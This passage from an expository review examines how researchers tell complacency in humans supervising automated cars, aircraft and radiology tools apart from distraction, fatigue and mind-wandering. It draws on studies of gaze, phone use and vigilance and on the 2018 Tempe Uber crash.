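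Although these drivers were looking when they crashed, their behaviour over the preceding half hour was more mixed. An earlier analysis, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, found three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road ahead relatively little (true of 70% of the crashers), responding slowly to reminders to pay attention, and having an unusually high percent road centre. A rule that treated more time on the road centre as better would have missed the drivers in the last group.

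*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that experience with a system depends on the range of situations a driver has seen, not on hours or kilometres. This may help explain why half an hour of good driving was so persuasive. These drivers had watched the car follow another vehicle round a track many times but had never seen it meet an obstacle, so their experience was of almost no use in predicting what it would do when it met one.

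*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also distinguishes looking from acting. Drivers supervising a Level 2 car began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than drivers who were steering, and came closer to a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before they had to. But automation significantly changed how soon drivers first looked at a hazard in only one case, a pedestrian approaching from the left who did not step out. The authors suspect this result was due to chance, because there was no such difference in the version where he did step out, and he looked identical in both versions until then. The delay in acting seems to have come mostly after the first look.

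The same distinction matters in radiology, where Taib and colleagues' readers missed many more cancers with the AI although their overall fixation rate barely fell. A reader can miss a cancer because they never look at it, because they look too briefly to recognise it, or because they study it and judge it harmless. To tell these apart, a researcher has to mark the cancer as an area of interest and record whether the reader looked at it and for how long. If a reader looked at a cancer for several seconds and dismissed it, the AI may have changed their judgement, but it did not stop them looking.

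### Other reasons for a change in gaze

A change in where someone looks isn't enough to show that they have stopped supervising properly, since looking alone isn't enough to show that they were. Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, tested this with 60 people in a driving simulator. Each drove manually and with Level 2 automation. After 30 seconds of automated driving, the researchers altered the view of the road for about 90 seconds for all but one group of 15. A second group saw the road through a translucent grey filter, which the researchers called light fog. A third saw only an opaque grey screen, and the last saw the opaque screen with quiz questions on it.

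Goodridge and colleagues studied 38 people supervising a simulated Level 2 car with their hands off the wheel. On one of two drives, the participants also did a "2-back" task, in which they compared each new item in a sequence with the one two places earlier. The task takes mental effort but gives participants nothing to look at. Halin and colleagues had 29 people drive a simulated route six times. On three of those drives, a voice dictated sums such as 83 + 42. The drivers chose when to use adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering.

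The table gives some of the results. None of the changes in the left-hand column is a change in trust or complacency.

| What changed | What happened to gaze | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automation took over speed and steering | Horizontal dispersion was higher (8.4° against 6.9°) | Louw and Merat |
| Driver switched on cruise control | Horizontal dispersion was lower (7.3° against 8.7°) | Halin and colleagues |
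| Opaque screen hid the road | Vertical dispersion rose; horizontal was about the same | Louw and Merat |
| Quiz questions appeared on that screen | Horizontal dispersion was lower than with a clear view | Louw and Merat |
| Driver did a memory task | Stationary entropy fell by 14 percentage points on average | Goodridge and colleagues |
| A vehicle was in front | Gaze narrowed slightly | Goodridge and colleagues |
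| Medium traffic with roadworks replaced light traffic | Vertical dispersion was higher (7.2° against 6.5°) | Halin and colleagues |

The first two rows show opposite results, although both involve handing part of the driving to a machine. Drivers with cruise control still had to steer, which might have kept their eyes on the lane. They also chose when to use it, and may have picked stretches with less to look at. Either way, wider scanning is not a general sign of automation.

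Drivers who could see the whole road and drivers whose view was completely blocked by an opaque screen scanned from side to side by similar amounts, even though the second group could not have been monitoring traffic. The groups did differ in vertical gaze dispersion, which Louw and Merat attribute to the drivers with the blocked view looking back and forth between the screen and the dashboard as they waited for the road to reappear.

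The quiz had the opposite effect, keeping drivers' eyes near the middle of the screen, where the road would normally have been. A measure such as percent road centre could therefore have suggested that they were supervising the automation very well. Louw and Merat say that this narrowing of gaze cannot by itself directly indicate how far drivers were "out of the loop", a common term for having lost track of the driving situation. When the screen cleared and an alert sounded, the gaze patterns of all four groups became indistinguishable within three seconds. This is encouraging, but shows only that the drivers' eyes had returned to the road.

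Learning also affected where drivers looked. The vehicle in front braked sharply twice during the automated drive. In the three seconds after it began braking, horizontal gaze dispersion was 4.0° the first time and 6.8° the second. Louw and Merat think that drivers had learned to check the next lane in case they had to swerve. Someone who saw only these two figures might have concluded that the drivers had become less focused.

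Goodridge and colleagues' results are the most favourable to reading a person's state from their eyes. From their 38 drivers, they estimated that the memory task would lower stationary entropy in 92% of people. That figure includes people whose entropy would fall by only a trivial amount, so it doesn't mean that mental load could be detected 92% of the time. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 29 percentage points to a rise of 8. Transition entropy was much less consistent. It fell by 2 points on average, and they estimated that it would fall in only 66% of people.

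Age explained some of the variation, as both measures fell more in older drivers. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system might need different thresholds for drivers of different ages. It would also have to account for traffic, since drivers narrowed their gaze when there was a vehicle ahead, even though the researchers had told them to watch the entire road.

The period over which gaze is averaged can reverse a result. Over their whole drives, Halin and colleagues' participants looked at the road centre slightly less when they had sums to do (73% of the time, compared with 76%), although earlier research had mostly found that mental work concentrates gaze on the road. The researchers then separated the seven seconds or so that each sum took from the gaps between sums, and found that gaze narrowed while people were calculating and spread out in between. The average over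 the drive concealed this difference and might have led a researcher to conclude that mental work widens gaze.

The layout of a display also affects where people look, as Eisma and colleagues found when they moved the busiest dials to the edges of the screen. If a new control room has its automation panel off to one side and operators look at it less than they did in the old one, the panel's position is as good an explanation as complacency. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the same person at the same display, as Metzger and Parasuraman did. They can also keep traffic and workload constant. Outside a laboratory, an investigator would at least need a record of both.

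### What a camera in the car can detect

The first rules for driver monitoring concerned the driver's hands. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the European rules of 2017 allowed a driver to let go of the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, adopted in 2024, also requires Level 2 cars to monitor whether the driver is looking towards the road. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, gives credit for systems that recognise when a driver is distracted, drowsy or unresponsive. Cameras can detect much of this from the direction of the eyes and head and, for drowsiness, from eyelid movements.

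These are sensible things to detect. A driver who hasn't looked at the road for several seconds can't see a hazard there, whatever the reason, so a warning can be useful even if the system can't tell whether the driver is complacent. The requirements are also much easier to test than a requirement to detect complacency would be, because a tester can look away from the road for a set time and see whether the car responds.

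But the Swedish drivers were supervised in much this way. A researcher in the back seat watched them on video and triggered a message when they looked away for too long or too often, with stronger warnings if they ignored it. Drivers who had to hold the wheel got a message after five seconds with their hands off it and a sound after ten. Victor and colleagues report that the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

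The study can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because everyone who faced an object that the car would not avoid received them, and in the one experiment without reminders the car braked by itself. The reminders may well have prevented some crashes by keeping drivers' eyes on the road, but they could not reveal which of the drivers looking at the road expected the car to stop.

A better measure might account for what the driver needs to see. Halin and colleagues distinguish systems that record the direction of gaze from "purpose-based" ones, which define where a driver must gather information at each moment. Before a lane change, for example, such a system could check whether the driver looked at the mirror. It would be hard to build because it would need information about the road layout, the traffic rules and where the driver had looked recently. Halin and colleagues also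 warn that a driver could still look in all the right places while thinking about something else.

Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system is an assistant and needs an active driver to lead.

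## Distraction and secondary tasks

Secondary tasks are ambiguous evidence of overreliance. Researchers often treat them as a sign of it because a driver who looks away from the road while holding a phone can seem to believe that the car will manage without them. But people pick up phones for many reasons, and a secondary task can also distract a driver who would otherwise supervise the car well.

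### Why people turn to other tasks

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, suggest boredom, complacency and high trust as possible reasons why drivers of automated cars do other things. A fuller list has at least seven:

- Unjustified confidence: the driver assumes, without good evidence, that the car will cope, which is the belief behind complacency.
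- Justified confidence: the driver has good reason to think that nothing will need their attention for the next few seconds, or the car is at Level 3 and they don't have to watch it.
- Boredom: the driver finds watching a car drive itself tedious and wants something more interesting to do.
- Staying awake: the driver notices that they are getting sleepy and phones a friend. They are worried about their own monitoring, which is almost the opposite of complacency.
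- Competing duties: an employer expects quick replies to messages, or a child needs help.
- Habit: the driver reaches for the phone whenever it buzzes, as they do in an ordinary car.
- Instructions: a researcher has asked the driver to do the task, and may be paying them for it.

These causes predict different behaviour. A driver who uses a phone out of habit should use it just as much when steering by hand. A bored driver should lose interest in the phone when traffic gets heavier. A driver whose confidence in the automation is justified will put the phone down when conditions get worse, whereas one whose confidence is unjustified may carry on until a failure surprises them. A photograph of a driver holding a phone is consistent with all seven causes, and several can apply at once. For example, a driver might pick up the phone out of habit and keep reading because the car seems to be managing.

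### How much a phone tells an observer

Using a phone is still evidence of complacency if complacent drivers do it more than others. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 20% of drivers are complacent, and that 60% of them use a phone while the car drives, compared with 30% of other drivers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a phone user is complacent is

$$P(\text{complacent} \mid \text{phone}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.12}{0.36} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

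In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, 20 are complacent. Twelve of those 20 use a phone, as do 24 of the other 80. Seeing a driver use a phone therefore raises the probability of complacency from 20% to 33%. That is useful evidence, but an observer who calls every phone user complacent will be wrong two times in three and will miss the eight complacent drivers who don't use a phone. With complacency this rare, phone use would make complacency more likely than not only if complacent drivers were over four times as likely as others to use a phone.

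If a researcher tells everyone to use a phone, both rates are 100% and the probability stays at 20%. Doing an assigned task is therefore no evidence of what someone believed about the car, though assigning the task can show how distraction affects monitoring.

### Cause as well as symptom

Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, as in the 1993 gauge experiments. One likely reason is that a supervisor with nothing else to do has no reason not to watch the machine, however reliable they think it is. When they have other work, each look at the machine takes attention away from that work, so their opinion of the machine affects how often they look. The same opinion could then lead to good monitoring in one job and poor monitoring in another.

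The task can also do harm by itself. In the experiment by Louw and colleagues, 30 people each took two automated drives in a simulator. On both drives they read aloud words that appeared on roadside signs, which kept them looking at the road. On one drive they also had to find the upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16 on a touchscreen, as many times as they could. The automation switched off six times per drive, with no warning except a slight sideways movement of the car and a change on the dashboard display.

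Every driver eventually noticed every failure. But when they also had to search for arrows, they took longer to regain control and strayed out of their lane more often. The same people drove with and without the arrow task, in balanced order, so the result comes from the task itself rather than from differences between complacent and careful drivers.

The slower responses weren't necessarily a sign of complacency, either. The written instructions told drivers that they did not need to look out for failures, because "your main goal is to beat your score in the Arrows task". A driver who focused on the arrows instead of the road was following these instructions.

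In everyday driving, secondary tasks and overreliance could reinforce each other. A driver who trusts the car picks up a phone and misses the small mistakes that would have reduced that trust. If nothing serious happens, the driver may come to trust the car even more.

### Novices and experienced drivers

He and Donmez (2019), in *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, let people decide how much of a secondary task to do, which is closer to ordinary phone use. Of their 64 participants, 32 drove a simulator by hand and 32 used Level 2 automation. Half of the drivers in each condition were novices, who had held a licence for less than three years. The rest had held a full licence for at least eight years and had driven more than 20,000 km in the past year. Half of the novices and half of the experienced drivers in each condition had a touchscreen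 beside them, where they could scroll through ten phrases to find the one that matched a rule, much as someone might search for a song. Each combination of driving condition, experience and touchscreen access therefore had only eight people.

When driving by hand, novices and experienced drivers tapped the screen at similar rates. With automation, novices tapped it 58% more often than experienced drivers, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 133%. Novices with automation also tapped more than twice as often as novices without it, while the difference for experienced drivers was not statistically significant.

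It would be easy to conclude that automation makes novices complacent, but other results point elsewhere. Drivers with the task rated their drives about two points riskier, on a ten-point scale, than drivers without it, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that all was well. They also had a reason to take the risk, because the researchers had promised a bonus of up to $8 that depended partly on the task. (Everyone got the full bonus in the end.)

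The secondary task raised workload ratings among people driving manually but had no significant effect on ratings among people using automation. He and Donmez suggest that drivers with automation felt they had spare capacity. It is debatable whether they were wrong to use it. The automation could handle everything that happened in the main drives, but drivers had seen a failure during practice, so they had some reason to stay alert.

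Age may explain part of the difference between novices and experienced drivers, because the experienced drivers were almost 13 years older on average. The researchers tested the automation group about four months after the manual group and did not randomly assign people to the two groups. "Experience" here means driving experience in general. Most people in the automation group had never used such a system, so the experiment can't show how people behave once they are used to one.

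Which drivers appear more distracted also depends on whether researchers count all glances or only long ones. Over both kinds of driving, experienced drivers glanced at the screen 34% more often than novices but made 62% fewer glances of more than two seconds.

### Typing in a car they did not trust

In two tests with real cars, people absorbed in their phones tended to say that they didn't trust the car, which suggests that phone use is not a reliable sign of trust.

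Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, analysed data from 13 people on a closed track with no other traffic. Each drove at 60 km/h in a car that kept itself in its lane, under three conditions: with no other task, while reading tongue twisters aloud from a phone, and while typing tongue twisters on a phone with an unfamiliar keyboard layout. Twenty seconds after they let go of the wheel, the car signalled them to take over.

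| | No task | Reading | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the road | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Average time to take the wheel | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 1.21 s |
| Drivers who said they trusted the automation | 11 | 6 | 3 |

Morales-Alvarez and colleagues took the drivers' absorption in the phone as a sign of trust in the automation, but acknowledged that the drivers' own reports did not fit that view. Ten of the 13 drivers said they did not trust the car while typing, and they presumably typed because the researchers had asked them to.

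A follow-up by Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, tested 14 participants in a car that controlled both steering and speed. At 50 km/h, their average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 was 4.15 with no other task and 2.69 when they typed a text backwards. This difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison of the two conditions, but a test of all four conditions together showed no significant effect, so the evidence is fairly weak.

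People's answers about trust may also reflect the risk they face, as well as their opinion of the car. A driver whose eyes and hands are busy is in more danger if the automation fails, and might report less trust in the car even if they think it is just as capable as before.

Another task in the follow-up was to find three screws in a bag of small chocolate balls, which drivers could do largely by touch. At 50 km/h, their looks at the road lasted 11.7 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 seconds when typing. Yet they took about as long to regain control as when typing (1.38 and 1.35 seconds), and longer than with no task (0.76 seconds). Eye tracking alone would not have revealed this delay.

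### Four weeks with a new car

The best evidence about whether people choose to be distracted comes from those who use automation in their own time and are free to ignore their phones. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks while instruments recorded every trip. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds steering to keep the car in the centre of its lane.

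Reagan and colleagues counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling an electronic device or had taken their hands off the wheel. The longer drivers had been using Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged. They became significantly more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually. With cruise control alone, drivers were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often as the study went on.

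One would expect this if drivers were growing complacent, but phone use can also rise for other reasons. In the invented example, 36% of all drivers used a phone. If the share of complacent drivers doubled from 20% to 40%, phone use would rise to 42%. It would also rise to 42% if complacency stayed the same but boredom or habit raised phone use among the other drivers from 30% to 37.5%. Drivers may also have used their phones more because they had correctly learned which stretches of road the car handled well.

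The contrast with cruise control suggests that the opportunity to do other things matters, since someone using cruise control still has to steer, which makes it harder to use a phone. Trust alone doesn't obviously explain the contrast, because other research has found that drivers trust adaptive cruise control more than lane-keeping systems. The trial had only ten volunteers, too few to settle the question, and letting go of the wheel is different from failing to watch the road.

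### The evidence in 2026

The trial's main result is consistent with the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies published since 2017, which concludes that drivers are more likely to do secondary tasks with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. In one study of everyday driving, people experienced with such systems were nearly twice as likely to do these tasks with the system on as with it off. People new to the technology tended to do them less.

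Not every study agrees. The review describes an on-road study in which drivers made phone calls and did other mentally distracting things as often with automation as without it, and were slightly less inclined to text with it on. In another study, Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time while using Autopilot.

The most direct evidence for unjustified confidence comes from a survey of Tesla owners and non-owners in China. People who understood the system less and trusted it more said they were more likely to use a phone, read or watch a video while it drove. High trust with poor understanding is close to unjustified confidence. But respondents only reported what they would do, and those without a Tesla had to imagine owning one. These answers were also the survey's measure of reliance, so it can't show whether doing other tasks is a good sign of reliance.

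If boredom or spare capacity were the main reason for secondary tasks, automation ought to leave drivers less engaged and less busy. The findings on both are mixed:

- Engagement: several on-road studies of people new to automation found that they were as engaged as when driving by hand. Other studies, which relied on drivers' own ratings and included simulators and experienced users, found lower engagement. The setting, the measure and the participants' experience all differed, so it is hard to say which accounts for the disagreement.
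- Workload: some of the 14 studies found that automation increased workload and some that it reduced it, but most found little or no difference.

Supervising a car can evidently be about as much work as driving it, at least for a while. The Department for Transport review suggests that drivers' attention may fall because they have too little to do, rely too much on the system, or are mentally tired from prolonged driving, but it does not establish how much each contributes.

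Most of the misuse studies it covers also did not specify whether drivers had misused the system on purpose. Those that did suggested that drivers had misunderstood what the car could do or their own responsibilities. Better instructions are more likely to help a driver who wrongly thinks the rules let them look away than one who knows the rules and ignores them.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had set a clear standard by banning operators from using phones, and it had fitted a camera that recorded where the operator looked.

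The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) analyses the video. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, for up to 26.5 seconds at a time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven looks of at least three seconds. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time, so one five-second look was enough to take up all of that time.

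The camera did not show what she was looking at, but it showed her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and placing it in the bottom of the console, out of view. Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The board concluded that her phone had visually distracted her.

The board then summarised research showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". But distraction can have other causes, even if complacency typically leads to it. As in the phone example, the board had grounds for thinking that complacent operators often look at phones, but it also needed to know how often operators who are not complacent do so.

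The board's formal statement of probable cause attributes the operator's failure to monitor to distraction by her phone, and mentions complacency only as something that Uber lacked adequate means of addressing. But Transport Topics, a trade publication, reported that an engineer at the board applied the term to the operator herself, who was only about 45 minutes into her shift.

There is a reasonable case that the operator was complacent. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Even 73 perfect trips would be compatible with a dangerous failure on about 4% of trips, by the same reasoning as for the driver with 300 trouble-free trips.

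Her training had covered the system's limitations, and she told investigators that operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. It would have been unjustified for her to assume that the car needed no watching, but there is no evidence that she did. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that it was handing back control, and she took over within three seconds. She may have expected another alert if anything went wrong. That would also have been a mistake, because the car was not designed to warn her as soon as it detected an emergency. Its alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

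Other explanations also fit the record. The board found no evidence of fatigue, but the operator may have been bored or interested in the show. Phone use may also have been a common habit among operators. Uber rarely checked its videos, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

Competing duties are another possible explanation. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, so the remaining operator had to both watch the road and log events on a tablet. The NTSB concluded that this had increased the demands on the operator, and cited research showing that complacency is lower in simple tasks. The operator said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

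Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later argued in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, that she had only been listening to the show, on a personal phone that lay on the passenger seat. They wrote that the phone by her knee was a work phone on which Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages. They added that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to keep them from becoming complacent.

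A defence lawyer's letter is partisan evidence, and this one conflicts with the operator's statement to investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. But if the lawyers were right, she was looking down to do her job and the show was a precaution against complacency. The measurements of her gaze would be the same under either account.

Scripps News reported both accounts when the case ended in July 2023. Prosecutors had originally charged the operator with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Because of the plea, no trial tested the competing accounts.

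The video shows that the operator watched the road much less than her job required, which is enough to explain why she did not see Herzberg in time. We can't tell from it whether she trusted the car too much. It would have helped to know how often she looked down when driving manually, since a habit or a stream of work messages should have drawn her eyes away from the road in either mode.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, whatever the reason.

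## Fatigue, boredom and wandering thoughts

People supervising a machine can miss a failure even when they know exactly how the machine fails. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, in a full-motion simulator. One of their duties was to call out assigned altitudes as the aircraft descended to them. Airlines give this job to the pilot who isn't flying, as a check on the one who is. The pilots missed 25% of the calls, even with an experimenter sitting behind them, and only one pilot made all nine.

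These pilots knew the aircraft and their duties very well. Tiredness, boredom and daydreaming can all cause lapses like theirs, even when the pilot makes no unjustified assumption about the automation. They can also produce much the same data as complacency, with fewer looks, slower reactions and missed failures.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. Observers watched a hand move round a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report its rare double steps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and psychologists now call such a decline the vigilance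 decrement.

These observers had no automation to be complacent about. But people who supervise automation also watch for rare signals over long periods, so the failures they miss late in a session may reflect an ordinary vigilance decrement.

*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review that found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes among military staff, air traffic controllers, lifeguards and others. But Hemmerich and colleagues report that individuals rarely follow the group's smooth average curve, so time on watch is a poor guide to how alert a particular person is.

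Some researchers attribute much of the decrement to a stricter threshold for responding, which may also explain some of the cancers that readers missed when using CAD. The signal detection model shows how large this effect could be. Take an observer with a sensitivity of 2 who has come from a practice session in which half of all looks contained a signal. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the best threshold is 1, and the observer catches 84% of signals. On watch, the observer learns that only one look in 50 contains a signal. The best threshold is now

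$$c^* = \frac{2}{2} + \frac{\ln 49}{2} \approx 2.95,$$

and the observer catches $\Phi(2 - 2.95)$, or about 17%. Detection has collapsed without any tiredness or loss of attention. Real observers probably don't adjust this far. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, recent studies link the decrement fairly consistently to stricter thresholds and to lapses of attention, and less consistently to a loss of sensitivity.

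Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, has argued that the decrement arises largely because laboratory experimenters impose a pointless watch on people who would never choose it. Some evidence supports this. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading, a high-stakes task, that found no loss of sensitivity over time. Casner and Schooler's pilots did no worse on later calls than on earlier ones, although their watches lasted only about 16 minutes and other duties kept interrupting them. But Hemmerich and colleagues also cite declines in realistic automated driving and military surveillance, so the laboratory can't be the whole explanation.

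### Too little to do, or too much?

Researchers also disagree about why performance falls. Some favor underload accounts, in which the job is so monotonous and undemanding that people get bored, do it mindlessly and start thinking about something else. Others favor overload accounts, in which continuous watching is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them.

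Experiments support both overload and underload as explanations for why performance declines over time. Consistent with overload, performance tends to decline more when signals are harder to tell apart or when people have slept badly. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when the task required people to remember locations. Consistent with underload, people sometimes do worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and making a task more varied can improve their performance. Early underload theories held that monotony simply lowers arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that this could not explain why people find watching so tiring and stressful. Later versions, based on mindlessness and mind-wandering,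 deal with that objection better.

Driving research usually presents the underload account as passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do, as opposed to active fatigue, which comes from having too much. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV notes in *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?* that passive fatigue does not come from a lack of things to see. A driver on a scenic road can therefore still suffer from it if the car does all the driving.

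Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, compared the two kinds of fatigue. In their second experiment, which had 168 participants, a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of the driver. Only passive fatigue, which they produced with automated driving, slowed braking and steering. It also made a crash more likely but did not affect a measure of vehicle control, so a test of ordinary steering could have missed the problem.

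*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) is the best-known driving study supporting the overload explanation. Participants watched for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They reacted more slowly as the drive went on and, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was too easy.

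The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 articles on partly automated driving, lists 15 critical events in each of Greenlee and colleagues' drives, or about one every three minutes. Saxby and colleagues' drivers faced only one. The review also cites an analysis of a highly automated test vehicle on real roads, in which the driver had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 110 km/h. Everyday supervision is probably closer to Saxby and colleagues' experiment, though a conscientious driver who constantly searches the road for hazards may find it as stressful as Greenlee and colleagues' participants found their task.

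Several newer theories combine the two accounts. One holds that performance is best at a moderate workload and worse above or below it, which some experiments support and others don't. Another, the opportunity-cost model, holds that people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing with a task against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. This resembles the calculation of how often a supervisor ought to look, in which each look had a drawback. The model also makes fatigue harder to separate from complacency, since people who seem tired may be watching less partly because they underestimate the benefit of watching.

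### Evidence from real roads

On-road studies have produced conflicting results on whether automation reduces alertness. McWilliams and Ward describe a 2018 experiment by Biondi and colleagues, in which 22 people drove on a highway and pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with partial automation than when driving manually, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Their heart rates were also lower with automation.

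Two of Biondi's co-authors later worked on a longer study that found almost the opposite. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues tested people who were new to driver assistance, then tested them again after they had used a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks. At first, the behavioural results suggested that drivers paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. By the second test, their attention with automation had fallen significantly, but only on the easier stretch of highway. Recordings of brain activity showed no sign of reduced attention, and video from their commutes showed no more fatigue or fidgeting with automation than in manual driving.

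This is good evidence that partial automation doesn't inevitably make people tired. But the drivers could choose when to use it during their commutes, and they used it less when driving was more demanding. They also said they grew more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got to know the system. That could be growing complacency or a fair judgement about easy roads, and neither would necessarily show up as fatigue on video.

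Methods of measuring alertness can also affect it. A vibrating button gives a bored driver something to do and, like a phone call to a friend, may help them stay awake. McWilliams and Ward suggest that this could explain why response times did not consistently slow in experiments where drivers had to respond to one of two sounds and ignore the other.

### Measuring mind-wandering

Mind-wandering means thinking about something other than the task at hand, whether on purpose or without noticing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites estimates that people do it between 24% and 60% of the time.

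Researchers can't observe thoughts directly, so they interrupt people and ask about them. In a later experiment, reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people supervised an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. About every two minutes, a questionnaire appeared on a second screen, and they reported whether their attention had been on the task, on something related to the task (such as how well they were doing), on something unrelated (such as their last meal) or on an outside distraction. The second option matters because people who have just made a mistake may be thinking about it, and without that option they might have reported those thoughts as daydreaming.

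These questions, called thought probes, give a rough picture of a group but a poor one of an individual. Suppose someone's thoughts are off the task 36% of the time and a researcher asks them 20 times. If the answers are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{20}} \approx 0.11,$$

so the measured share could easily be anywhere from 15% to 57%. Asking more often would help, but each question also interrupts the task and reminds people to concentrate. Casner and Schooler found that answers given just before an altitude call did not predict whether the pilot would make it, and thought the questions might have acted as reminders.

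Mind-wandering may help explain why people miss failures on a display they are looking at, as they did with the superimposed gauges. People absorbed in their own thoughts process less of what they see and hear, which psychologists call perceptual decoupling. For example, people whose minds wander while they read take in less of the text.

### Do people daydream because they trust the machine?

If complacency were the main cause of mind-wandering, people's minds should wander more when they trust the automation more. Gouraud and colleagues tested this in the drone experiment by having each person supervise two versions of the autopilot on separate days. One chose the wrong way round an obstacle in 40% of cases and the other in 7%. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.93 for the first and 3.82 for the second, yet people were no more likely to report unrelated thoughts with the better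 autopilot. They did report them more often as time passed, in 30% of answers during the first ten minutes and 47% during the last ten.

This counts against a simple link between trust and mind-wandering, though not decisively. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Its autopilot made five mistakes in 50 minutes, which makes it far less reliable than a real one. Gouraud and colleagues also suggest that complacency may take longer than a single session to develop.

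Casner and Schooler's pilots provide similar evidence. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 36% of their answers, and it made no significant difference whether the other pilot was using the highest level of automation or flying entirely by hand. But with the automation on, they reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when they were responsible for flying and 41% when they were responsible for monitoring. Their minds evidently wandered because their job was to monitor, whether they were monitoring a machine or a colleague.

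The pilots also had some control over when their minds wandered. During the approach to the airport, there were long gaps between altitude calls, and 84% of the pilots' off-task thoughts fell within these gaps. These thoughts did little harm during the approach. Pilots who reported an unrelated thought soon after a call was due had made the call 92% of the time, compared with 70% for those who reported thinking about the flight. During the earlier descent, when calls came one after another, pilots who reported an unrelated thought had made the call 68% of the time, compared with 91% for those thinking about the flight. Seli and colleagues (2018) likewise found that people adjust their mind-wandering in anticipation of changes in a task's demands.

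A pilot who daydreams during a lull is assuming, often with good reason, that neither the automation nor the airspace will need attention for a while. Mind-wandering can therefore result from complacency, be a sensible use of a quiet moment, or simply happen because someone is tired. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if their probes cover only what the person was thinking about.

### Blinks and eyelids

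Carmakers want to recognise tired drivers without asking them questions. A widely used measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyes are closed. PERCLOS and the number and length of blinks tend to rise during long automated drives.

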